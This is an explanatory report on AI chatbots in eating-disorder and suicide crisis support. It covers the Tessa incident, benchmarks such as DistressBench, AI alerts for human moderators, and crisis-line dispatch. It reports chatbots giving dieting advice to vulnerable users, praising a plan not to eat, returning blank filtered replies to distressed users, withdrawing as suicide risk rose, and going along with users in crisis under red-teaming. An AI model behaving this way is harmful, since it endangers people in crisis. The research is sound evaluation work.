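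### From prevention to answering people who need help

The developers designed Tessa for people who did not yet have an eating disorder. Chan and colleagues report that the developers turned away anyone who screened positive for one and gave them details of other help, including NEDA's helpline. Once the helpline closed, people for whom Tessa was unsuitable would have found Tessa on the website but no helpline.

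NEDA may have begun extending Tessa to new users earlier. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led the trial, told The Hospitalist in 2022 that NEDA had agreed to offer Tessa to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as those at high risk, but the Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that NEDA offered it only to those at risk. Either way, the trial had not tested Tessa on people who were already ill, or on children like the 11-year-old who wrote to the helpline.

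The trial also differed from a helpline in that the chatbot's script set the topic and users answered Tessa's questions, whereas people who contact a helpline bring their own. Tessa handled anything its writers hadn't expected poorly. Chan and colleagues found that this was its most common problem when they reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to "take a moment to pat yourself on the back". The team changed the reply to a neutral thank-you, which no longer praised the answer but still didn't address the danger.

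Tessa had a crisis module that detected certain words and referred users to a crisis hotline. Users triggered it nine times during the study, at least once by mistake, when a user wrote "hurting myself" to describe talking negatively about her body. In May 2023, a Vice reporter typed "I hate my body" to Tessa and got no reply (*Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*).

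Fitzsimmons-Craft told WHYY that Tessa was not an open-ended tool that would give people a listening ear, "maybe like the helpline was". The trial supported its researchers' claims about prevention, but it gave NEDA no evidence that Tessa could help the people who had been contacting the helpline.

### The weight-loss advice

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May after hearing about the closure. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, its suggestions included "healthy eating habits". She asked for more detail, and it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week. It advised her to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. It also recommended calipers for measuring body fat, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that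 gave bad advice*. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse, though it may be reasonable for someone who needs to lose weight for their health.

Maxwell says in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) that NEDA at first posted on social media that her account was a lie, then deleted the post when she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tested Tessa and got similar advice. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots.

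Thompson said that people had been trying to trick Tessa, and that only about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over that holiday weekend were harmful. The count came from Cass, the company that operated Tessa. That is 0.1% of messages, but the share of users who received harmful advice could have been much higher. If a typical conversation ran to 50 messages, up to 5% of the roughly 500 conversations could have contained a harmful reply. The rate may have been unusually high because many users that weekend were deliberately testing Tessa with questions about weight loss, but people with eating disorders are also quite likely to ask about losing weight.

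Thompson also told The Wall Street Journal that 5,200 earlier users had made no complaints. Yet in October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organisation, had reported that Tessa was telling her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording was quickly removed.

### How generative replies got into Tessa

The developers had said Tessa could not "go off the rails" because they wrote its replies in advance. But in 2022 Cass, formerly called X2AI, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called this part of a "systems upgrade" and said NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson said NEDA was never told and would not have approved it.

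NEDA's public statements fit Thompson's account. That May, a spokesperson still told Vice that Tessa followed "predetermined pathways". Rauws, however, told Michigan Public that NEDA had reported an unsuitable generative answer to Cass earlier in 2023. Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen a warning sign, though they may not have realised the answer was generative.

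Cass had taken some precautions. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers. The weight-loss advice came with a suggestion to consult a health care provider. The main problem remained that advice suitable for the general public could be dangerous for Tessa's users.

Chan and colleagues had recommended reviewing transcripts regularly even after a chatbot was finished, because any change could introduce new faults. Their own reviews had taken at most 60 hours over six months, plus meetings. Similar checks after the upgrade might have shown that Tessa was generating new answers. The checks would have been less likely to catch the dieting advice if few users had asked about weight loss before that weekend.

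Generative AI can't be blamed for everything that went wrong, because the scripted version had praised a user for planning not to eat. Rauws said the snack advice was also scripted, although Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Tessa's bad advice is weak evidence of how a current model would reply. The organisational failure is more relevant today, because a vendor can still change a chatbot after a trial, and the trial's results may then no longer apply to the product people are using.

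### After the closure

The helpline closed on 1 June, leaving neither it nor Tessa available on NEDA's website. People could still text Crisis Text Line, which NEDA already advertised. NEDA's *Get Help* page later offered a screening questionnaire, a directory of treatment providers, and phone numbers for 988 and helplines run by other organisations. In October 2026 the "Get Help" menu on NEDA's home page still listed no NEDA helpline.

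One of those organisations, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, took over NEDA's old phone number and redirected it to a helpline staffed by licensed therapists. In *Helpline Acquisition & Expanded Services* (2023), the Alliance reports 75% more calls than a year earlier. Some callers may have received more expert help than NEDA's volunteers could give, although they were less likely to reach a peer supporter. The Alliance's helpline took calls and was open only on weekdays, but a NEDA volunteer said some young people had nobody to talk to except through the web chat.

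The Alliance can have taken on only a small part of NEDA's demand. A later page, *About The Alliance*, reports more than 6,656 calls since the start of the year, 175% more than in 2023. Even if all those callers would otherwise have contacted NEDA, their calls would equal about a tenth of the requests NEDA handled in 2022. Other helplines will have taken some of the rest. No published study appears to have followed the people who lost the service, so nobody knows how many found help elsewhere, turned to a chatbot or gave up.

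Tessa's developers have returned to prevention. Fitzsimmons-Craft is leading a trial of a version for teenagers aged 13 to 17, which again excludes anyone who already has an eating disorder, according to TrialX. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested a different scripted chatbot on people waiting for eating disorder treatment, a group that Tessa's original trial left out.

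No crisis or support line is documented as having replaced its staff with AI since 2023, though a small service could have done so unnoticed. Even NEDA never ran Tessa alone in place of the helpline, because it withdrew the chatbot first. The Social Science Research Council describes only uses of AI that assist helpline staff, such as checking the quality of conversations and simulating callers so that new responders can practise.

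## Recognising suicide risk in a conversation

Tessa's crisis module reacted to particular words, whatever the user meant by them. Matching words is a poor way to judge danger because people often hint at suicide without naming it, and many who mention death have no wish to die. Human responders and newer chatbots can also draw on the rest of the conversation.

### What there is to notice

The simplest way to recognise suicide risk is to ask about it. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, cite research showing that a direct question doesn't plant the idea of suicide and may ease suicidal thoughts. But asking reveals the risk only if the person answers honestly. About 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour tell nobody, according to Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) in *Suicide risk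 assessment*, a review of the evidence. People who contact a crisis line have already reached out, but they may begin with a vague question, such as what the point of trying is.

On the phone, a responder can also hear slurred speech, crying or a flat voice. A long silence might mean the caller is thinking, has put the phone down or is losing consciousness, and the responder can listen for clues and ask. On a text line, a five-minute gap looks the same whatever the cause. It is unclear how much these sounds improve a responder's judgment. The main tests of AI all used written text, so they didn't measure how well a chatbot that accepts speech would interpret a caller's voice.

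Risk can also change during the conversation. Teismann and colleagues note that suicidal thoughts vary a great deal in intensity and that people can move quickly from deciding to acting. An answer at the start of a call may be out of date by the end, so a responder has to keep paying attention and sometimes ask again. Between 11% and 17% of people in the studies Teismann and colleagues cite said that neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan had preceded their attempt.

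### The limits of prediction

Noticing that someone is suicidal is different from predicting whether they will attempt suicide, which nobody does well. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years that followed people over time. Known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over that period. But few of the studies tested several factors together, and a responder would consider more than one when judging a caller's risk.

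Combining factors doesn't help much either. Teismann and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 37 studies of psychiatric patients, in which only 5.5% of those in the high-risk groups died by suicide over about five years, compared with 0.9% of the others. Of the patients who died by suicide, 44% had been outside the high-risk groups. In another meta-analysis, clinicians' own predictions of which patients would injure themselves after leaving hospital were only slightly better than chance.

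Suicide is harder to predict over the next few hours or days, the period crisis responders have to think about, because so few people die in any short period. Teismann and colleagues give the example of 100,000 patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, about 57 of whom would die by suicide in the first week. Suppose a method correctly flagged 56% of those who would die and cleared 79% of the rest. It would flag about 32 of the 57, along with about 21,000 people who would survive the week, or around 660 false alarms for each correct warning. Machine learning can use thousands of factors at once, but it hasn't overcome this difficulty.

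A responder doesn't need to forecast anything to see that a caller who has just taken pills needs help immediately. Judging imminent risk is better understood as deciding whether the present danger is serious enough to act on. Teismann and colleagues recommend asking about the person's current thoughts, intentions and plans, what is driving the crisis, and what would make them feel safer. It would be unfair to fault a chatbot for failing to predict suicides, but reasonable to expect it, like a human responder, to notice what a person discloses and ask about what they have left out.

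### Early tests of chatbots

The first tests gave poor results. One study reviewed by Elbarbary and colleagues tested 29 commercial mental health chatbots, and none met the standard for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis. In another, researchers put 30 questions about suicide, which experts had sorted by risk, to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 times each, collecting 9,000 answers. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the most dangerous ones, but their answers did not distinguish between the intermediate risk levels. ChatGPT and Claude also directly answered some questions about guns and poisons whose answers could help someone to die.

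The same generation of models did better on a written test. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) describes a test with 24 scenarios, each followed by possible replies from a clinician. Claude judged the replies better than psychiatrists had in earlier studies, ChatGPT scored about as well as master's-level counsellors, and Gemini scored roughly the same as school staff without training in suicide intervention. All three tended to rate replies as more appropriate than experts did. However, the models only had to judge replies, which is easier than writing one to a suicidal person.

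### Noticing without asking

More recent evidence suggests that chatbots now detect risk much more reliably than they ask about it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked VERA-MH, a safety test developed at the mental health company Spring Health, where the researchers work. AI systems played ten fictional users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians then rated each conversation.

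Clinicians faulted the chatbot for missing risk in only 1.5% of their ratings on risk detection. But in 53.3% of their ratings on the next step, assessing that risk, they saw a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Human responders in the monitoring studies also often failed to ask, but their rate isn't comparable. Many of those callers had given no sign of being suicidal, while clinicians saw at least some risk in most of the simulated users.

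The study was mainly a check on the test itself. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge using the same scoring guide reached 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view, so developers could reasonably use it to screen new models cheaply. They would still need clinicians, because the four AI judges caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

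### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Scale AI in October, is the most detailed test so far. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations, with the user's side written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. The conversations cover 23 kinds of distress, including suicide planning, grief, psychosis and the aftermath of a suicide attempt. The user writes one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

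For each conversation, a clinician settled on a list of criteria for a good reply and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. There are about ten criteria per conversation and 6,901 in total. A reply's score is the combined weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the combined weight of all the criteria. Suppose the list has three:

- Gives the number of the 988 Lifeline (weight 18).
- Acknowledges the person's pain (weight 12).
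- Recognises that the person may be suicidal (weight 10).

A reply that recognises the danger earns 22 of the 40 points (55%) if it is warm but leaves out the number, and 28 (70%) if it is blunt but gives the number. A model's overall score is its average across all 718 conversations, each run three times.

Three AI models decided by majority vote whether a reply met each criterion. In a sample of 75 conversations, their majority verdicts agreed more closely with individual clinicians (0.73, on a similar scale of agreement) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64).

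Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, scored highest with 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and the clinicians' reference answers scored 98.7%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, came last with 41.2%, mainly because it often failed to recognise that the user was in crisis. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%. The table gives the share of weighted criteria that models met in each of the seven areas.

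| Area | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable resources, such as 988 | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offering practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating that it is not a clinician or a substitute for care | 8.3% | 84.6% |

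Most current models recognise distress and seldom suggest anything harmful, and they perform about as well whether users express explicit or vague intent to harm themselves. The earlier verdict on the 29 apps therefore no longer describes what the best models can do, though an app that runs on a weak model could still fail badly.

Models may still have difficulty with degrees of risk, though in a different form. Their replies came little closer to what clinicians wanted as the danger grew: average scores were 70.5% when the user was having suicidal thoughts, 70.0% when they were planning and 71.9% when they were already acting. Because clinicians set different criteria for each case, these similar scores don't mean that the models gave everyone the same reply.

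Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of attempts. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with an escalating user, but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide. The evidence suggested that a content filter was the cause, although Rein and colleagues could not tell whether it belonged to the model's provider or to the service they used to access the model. The rate of blank replies fell to 1.7% with the next version, Fable 5.1. An agitated person who gets no reply might well take it as rejection, and a test that counts every refusal as safe would not have detected the problem.

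### Recognising the crisis and missing a step

The central finding of DistressBench is that in 35.3% (12,824 of 36,337) of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, its final reply missed at least one resource action that the clinician had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest.

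Even when the models missed an action, they usually offered some route to human help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, chosen at random, and found that 94.5% offered such a route and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. In 5.5% the model offered no route, and in 8% it offered none that suited the level of risk. Because conversations with a missed action made up 35.3% of recognised crises, the models offered no route to a human in about 1.9% of recognised crises, or roughly one in 50.

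Even a rate this low would affect many people. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If 1.9% of them were given no route to human help, that would be around 23,000 people a week, though the rate in real conversations could be quite different.

The judges counted only the last reply, which makes the gap look larger than it would to a user. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had suggested a route to help earlier but hadn't repeated it. Someone who received the 988 number two messages ago can scroll up to find it, though a person in acute distress might not.

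On the other hand, the 35.3% leaves out conversations in which the model did not fully recognise the crisis, about a third of the total. Some of these failures were probably less serious than they sound. Clinicians often disagreed over recognition, apparently because the criteria didn't specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could simply act on it.

The models' omissions do not seem to come from inability. In a follow-up experiment, Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply beside a clinician's reply that met a criterion they had missed. For criteria making up 85% of the missed weight, the model could identify which reply met the criterion when told what the criterion was, but did not consider that reply the better one to send. Better instructions or training might therefore change the behaviour fairly easily. But the models may sometimes have been right, and the clinicians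 may have asked for more than a frightened person could take in. The experiment can't settle this because it measured only preferences, not how replies affect people.

### What the clinicians' 98.7% means

The clinicians' ten-point lead over the best AI does not establish that humans do better, because the clinicians could see the criteria when they prepared their reference answers and the models could not. The clinicians could also revise their answers, with nobody waiting for a reply. Their score of 98.7% shows that the criteria can be met, but it is weak evidence of how well a volunteer would do when handling two live chats at three in the morning.

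A fair human comparison would give the same conversations to ordinary responders, without showing them the criteria, and score their replies the same way. DistressBench has no such group. Monitoring studies have found that responders often leave out basic questions, so their average could be well below 98.7%, and perhaps below that of the best models. They might also lose points for brevity, because longer replies tend to meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the typical model. A 747-word reply takes about five minutes to read aloud, which is a lot to ask of a person in crisis. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, the leading model fell to seventh place. That adjustment is probably too harsh, since a safety plan or a list of contacts takes up space.

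AI also shaped the standard the models had to meet. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted most of the criteria and reference answers from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then revised these drafts, rewording 88.5% of the criteria and adding 1,731 of their own. But the seven areas came from the drafting instructions, which is why nearly every list includes a statement that the chatbot is not a clinician. Leaving that area out raises models' scores by at most about four points and doesn't change their ranking.

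The simulated users are a more serious limitation. Each user's messages are fixed in advance, so they can't become calmer after a good reply or angrier after a bad one. Stamatis and Hull (2026), from the chatbot company Slingshot AI, argue that nobody knows how closely small simulated tests resemble the way people write to chatbots. To get closer to ordinary use, they audited more than 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, although Slingshot AI has an interest in the result because the chatbot is its own product.

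It is also uncertain whether a higher score means a better reply. In the DistressBench study, the replies clinicians were willing to send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, by their own marking, compared with 58.2% for the replies they would not send. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed about which replies were fit to send. DistressBench is weak evidence about how well models support a person in crisis, though it is good evidence about what they include and leave out.

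### When the conversation goes on

Three messages are too few to show how a chatbot behaves once someone has begun to confide in it. Judd and colleagues at Sentio University and UL Research Institutes studied slightly longer conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model released in April 2025. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. After each of the model's 829 replies, they recorded whether the reply named the risk, showed empathy, suggested help or invited the client to keep talking.

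The model invited the client to continue in only 14% of replies, and did so less often as the conversation went on. For a client who disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first message to 0.8% at the seventh. Yet the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to contact someone, and it became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the client disclosed more. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* argues that this withdrawal is a failure, and that it is much harder to see than an openly harmful reply.

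The study's design can't show that the disclosures caused the model to withdraw. Each message added another risk factor, so risk rose with the length of the conversation, and the model might have stopped inviting replies just as quickly in a long conversation about an ordinary topic such as moving house. Only one therapist rated each reply, and the study tested only one model, which newer models have since surpassed.

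Sentio University's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, an earlier comparison of six models, found that Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited more conversation, while the other four rarely or never did. It does not settle which approach is safer. Continuing may help a person feel supported and give them time to reach a human responder. But a chatbot can do little to keep anyone safe, so it may be more responsible to end the exchange and insist that the person contact someone who can. That depends partly on whether the person will make the call, because if they won't, ending the exchange leaves them on their own.

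Much longer conversations may bring different problems. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite behave badly. They succeeded in 18. The most common failure was going along with the user during a crisis, which is almost the opposite of withdrawal. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, the result doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

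### AI alerts for human staff

AI can also look for suicide risk while a human holds the conversation. Supportiv, an American company, runs anonymous group chats in which up to five people with similar problems talk to one another under a trained moderator. An AI model scans the messages and alerts the moderator to possible suicide risk. The moderator then decides whether to ask, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" Moderators can also ask this without an alert.

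Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), all current or former Supportiv employees, analysed 169,181 of these chats from 2024 in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*. They compared the AI alerts with the moderators' decisions, which they treated as correct.

| | Moderator identified risk | Moderator identified no risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI raised an alert | 12,602 | 14,735 |
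| AI raised no alert | 1,799 | 140,666 |

The AI caught 87.5% of the cases that moderators identified, but only 46.1% of its alerts were correct, so moderators had to check more than two alerts for each real case. That is probably worthwhile, because asking a needless question does much less harm than missing a suicidal person. In roughly four out of five cases, the AI alerted the moderator before the moderator asked about suicide. In cases of active suicidal intent, the moderator asked an average of 71 seconds after the alert.

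Shukla and colleagues claim that everyone whom the AI cleared was not suicidal, but by their own figures, moderators found 1,799 cases without an alert. The true number of misses is probably higher, because a case that both the AI and the moderator overlooked counts as a correct result. Moderators could also see the alerts, which may have influenced their decisions and made the AI look more accurate than it was. The study had no comparison group of chats without AI, so it can't show that the alerts helped moderators respond sooner, and they might have noticed the same messages a few seconds later without them.

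The paper also says that 3.19% of chats involved suicidal thoughts, but this figure is a share of user visits. The share of chats would be about 8.5%, because several people take part in each chat.

Text lines can use similar software to sort their queues. It reads people's first messages while they wait and moves those who seem to be in most danger to the front. This matters most when waits are long, as they were for 988 texters in the summer of 2024. If the software were as accurate as Supportiv's and 85 of every 1,000 people waiting were suicidal, it would move about 74 of them forward, along with 87 people who were not suicidal. The other 11 suicidal people would wait longer than if the line had answered everyone in order. Real queue sorting could be less accurate, because a queue sorter may have only one message to read, while Supportiv's model could read a whole chat.

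The two uses therefore have different consequences when the AI misses someone. A Supportiv moderator is already in the chat and can still notice the person, as moderators did in those 1,799 cases. In a queue, nobody is reading yet, so a person whose first message hides the danger has to wait behind people whose messages only sound worse. Moderators may also rely on the alerts and read less closely between them, which would make them less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

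## Getting help to someone in danger

When a caller is in immediate danger, a crisis centre can bring in a relative, a mobile crisis team or an ambulance crew. A chatbot can usually only advise the person to contact someone.

### When a responder judges that risk is imminent

The responder first tries to keep the caller talking, because most of the later steps depend on the caller's help. The 988 Lifeline expects responders to do this even when a caller is holding a gun or standing on a bridge, since talking may still lower the danger.

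The two of them then look for steps the caller will accept. The caller might agree to a safety plan for the next few hours, put pills or a gun out of reach, or ask a friend to come over. If that isn't enough, the centre can send a mobile crisis team where one exists, and as a last resort it calls the emergency services. The order is not fixed, because someone who has already overdosed may need an ambulance at once.

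Sometimes the caller is a worried relative or friend. The responder then tries to reach the person at risk directly, for instance through a three-way call, and may ask the caller to remove dangerous items, stay with the person or take them to hospital.

Gould and colleagues' 2016 study covered 491 imminent-risk calls. The table shows the percentage of these calls in which responders took each of the main steps. A single call could involve several steps.

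| Step | Caller agreed | Caller did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Caller acted to reduce the risk, for example by working on a safety plan | 43.6% | – |
| Centre arranged a follow-up call | 28.9% | – |
| Another person helped to keep the caller safe | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Caller got rid of means | 13.2% | – |
| Mobile crisis team | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Caller travelled alone to a hospital or walk-in clinic | 4.3% | – |
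| Another person took the caller to hospital | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Police, sheriff or ambulance | 19.1% | 24.6% |

On 192 calls (39.1%), the responder judged that the danger had eased enough to make emergency services unnecessary. On 188 of these, the caller had agreed to at least one less invasive step. Responders sent emergency services on 213 calls (43.4%). On the remaining 86, the responder did not report that the danger had eased enough, but nobody sent emergency services. On 67 of those, the caller had agreed to something else, such as going to hospital.

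Persuasion worked much less often with the callers in most danger. Risk eased enough on 76% of calls in the group with the lowest risk and highest engagement, compared with 15% in the group with the highest risk and lowest engagement. The figure was 27% for calls from intoxicated people and 50% for calls from sober people. All these figures are based on the responder's opinion at the end of the call, and nobody checked whether the callers stayed safe.

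Responders made little progress on access to means. They recorded that the caller had means available on 86.6% of calls, but the caller agreed to get rid of them on only 13.2%. That gap is large, even though some means can't be removed and a friend may have dealt with others.

A chatbot could help with the first step in the table, and it could ask about pills or a gun. It might have handled some of the 192 calls just as well. But a human responder who keeps talking to someone on a bridge can still send a crew if talking fails, and a chatbot cannot.

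### Emergency dispatch and its critics

Dispatch depends on arrangements that centres make in advance. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires each centre to seek a formal agreement with its nearest 911 call centre and with any mobile crisis team in its area. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analysed reports from centres that answered nearly two million calls between late 2019 and September 2023. The centres requested emergency services on 38,759 of these calls (2.0%), but on about 5,600 of those, roughly one in seven, the crew could not find the person.

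Drapeau works for Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the network and has long reassured the public that fewer than 2% of calls lead to dispatch. That figure is relevant to someone who calls about loneliness, but it can mislead someone who is planning to die tonight. Among calls that the centres classed as imminent risk, 24.8% led to emergency services being sent without the caller's consent, almost the same share as in the 2016 study. The newer data are poor, so the match may be a coincidence. Centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some dispatches may have followed calls not classed as imminent risk.

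Callers also can't tell how readily a particular centre will send the police. In a 2007 sample of four centres, the share of calls that led to dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Differences between callers may explain some of this range, but in its policy the network interpreted it as a sign that centres handled imminent risk very differently.

In an April 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults by Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring law enforcement, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they would end up in jail. The poll can't show how many people in crisis stay away for these reasons. About 0.8% of all calls led to dispatch without consent. If that rate still held in September 2025, about 3,500 calls did so that month.

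The hotline Trans Lifeline calls for an end to interventions without consent. 988 revised its policy in December 2022. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, an online magazine critical of psychiatry, that the new policy was "not that different" in practice from the old one. The 2024 revision goes further on paper, requiring centres to look for local alternatives and give them priority over a 911 call (988 Lifeline, 2024). That helps only where alternatives exist, and responders must still request dispatch without consent when everything else has failed.

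The network itself accepts the critics' main point, that involuntary rescue can traumatise people and deter them from seeking help again. Gould and colleagues explain that this is partly why its policy made such rescue a last resort. The best argument for keeping it is that someone who has already begun an attempt may be losing consciousness and unable to consent. In the 2016 study, responders sent help without the caller's cooperation in nearly half of the 99 calls from people who had begun an attempt.

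There is little outcome evidence to settle the dispute. The 2016 study did not follow up with callers, and the later interviews with 437 callers excluded anyone who had needed emergency services. It is therefore unclear how many lives sending emergency services saves, or how many people it deters from using crisis lines.

For someone who would otherwise tell nobody, a chatbot that cannot send the police may be the only place where they speak openly. Crisis lines can't easily match this advantage while they can still send the police. But the chatbot also can't send help if the person takes an overdose during the conversation.

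### Follow-up calls

Even a successful call may not keep someone safe for long, since about 41% of the 437 callers had suicidal thoughts again within weeks. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2014), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 654 callers and found that only about half of those referred for mental health care went on to use it.

A follow-up call doesn't rely on the person to seek help again. In *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues studied 550 suicidal callers whom 41 responders at six centres rang back. Of those interviewed, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves and 90.6% said it had kept them safe. People who received more calls were more likely to report a benefit, according to SPRC's *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide* (2017). Gould and colleagues note in their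 2025 paper that callers at higher risk and those who had attempted suicide before were also more likely to report a benefit.

These answers have the same weakness as other callers' accounts. People who disliked the calls may also have stopped answering them, which would make receiving more calls look more helpful.

Trials with hospital patients offer firmer evidence, though for a different group. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services*, a narrative review, describes a French trial of 605 patients discharged from emergency care. Some got a phone call either one month or three months later, and the rest got only their usual treatment. Over 13 months, repeat attempts did not differ significantly between the groups. This was the only phone follow-up study in the review that found no significant difference, so the evidence overall leans towards a benefit. The single call may also have been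 insufficient or come too late, whereas 988 centres aim to call within three days.

One patient in *Patient perspectives on an intervention after suicide attempt* compared the nurse who phoned to "a friend calling back to check in on me". Others found the calls intrusive when they came too often.

Chatbots can start contact too. Therabot sent its users daily prompts, and Tessa opened each of its conversations. But a 988 centre must try at least three times to reach someone who doesn't reply, and a responder who knows the caller's situation can decide whether the silence is worrying. When a user doesn't open a chatbot's notification, nothing happens unless the company has assigned someone to notice. A general-purpose chatbot that waits for the next message can't tell whether the user has recovered, lost interest or died.

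### Whether people use the number they see

The simplest way for a chatbot to connect someone with human help is to show a phone number. In tests, most current models offer some route to human help once they detect a crisis, even when they miss other steps. How much this helps depends on whether people call.

Search engines have shown similar notices for years. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, examined ten months of suicide-related Google and Bing searches in Britain, the United States, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Helpline notices made no detectable difference to whether people searched about suicide again. But the study didn't count calls to helplines, and a person might call, feel better and still search again later.

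*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial. Adverts appeared when people searched for suicide-related terms, and many people rang a national hotline from the page the advert opened. The usual helpline notice was probably already on their screens, so some people who ignore a standard notice will call after a different prompt. The wording and placement of a number may therefore matter a good deal.

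The closest evidence on chatbots comes from *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which asked 53 American adults to write about the most memorable time they had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. None had contacted a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

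That result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence about suicidal emergencies. Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts on that occasion, so most had a less obvious reason to call a suicide line. Over half had never tried a helpline. People who called a line and got good help might also have been less likely to remember the chatbot as the important part of what happened.

Many of the same people did take another constructive step after the conversation: 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. About 20 people therefore went on to contact another person. One called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it had calmed them enough to ring their regular therapist in the morning. The study can't show how many would have contacted someone anyway, and it recruited through a mental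 health charity's website and newsletter, whose readers may be unusually willing to seek help.

Their reasons for choosing AI only partly match the criticisms of crisis lines. About a third feared being judged by other people, a similar share had no professional or peer available at the time, and about a quarter did not want to burden anyone. Concern about police or forced treatment was not among the three most common reasons, so a better dispatch policy might bring few of these people to a helpline.

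Ajmani and colleagues suggest that chatbots should prepare people to contact someone before pressing them to do it. A chatbot could help the user choose one person to approach and plan what to say. This seems sensible for someone who is ashamed or unsure, but nobody has tested whether it leads more people to human help. It would also take time, and Ajmani and colleagues accept that it may not suit someone who needs help immediately.

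Transferring users directly to a crisis service would take less effort on their part than giving them a number to call. Therabot came close to this: its button connected users to a crisis service, and staff also contacted them. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, says she would like AI companies to work with services such as 988 so that a trained person can join the chat.

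Crisis lines would need many more staff to take transfers from chatbots. An estimated 1.2 million people a week indicate suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. If only 5% of them accepted a transfer, crisis lines around the world would receive about 260,000 extra contacts a month, more than a third of 988's current load.

### Alerting someone the user has chosen

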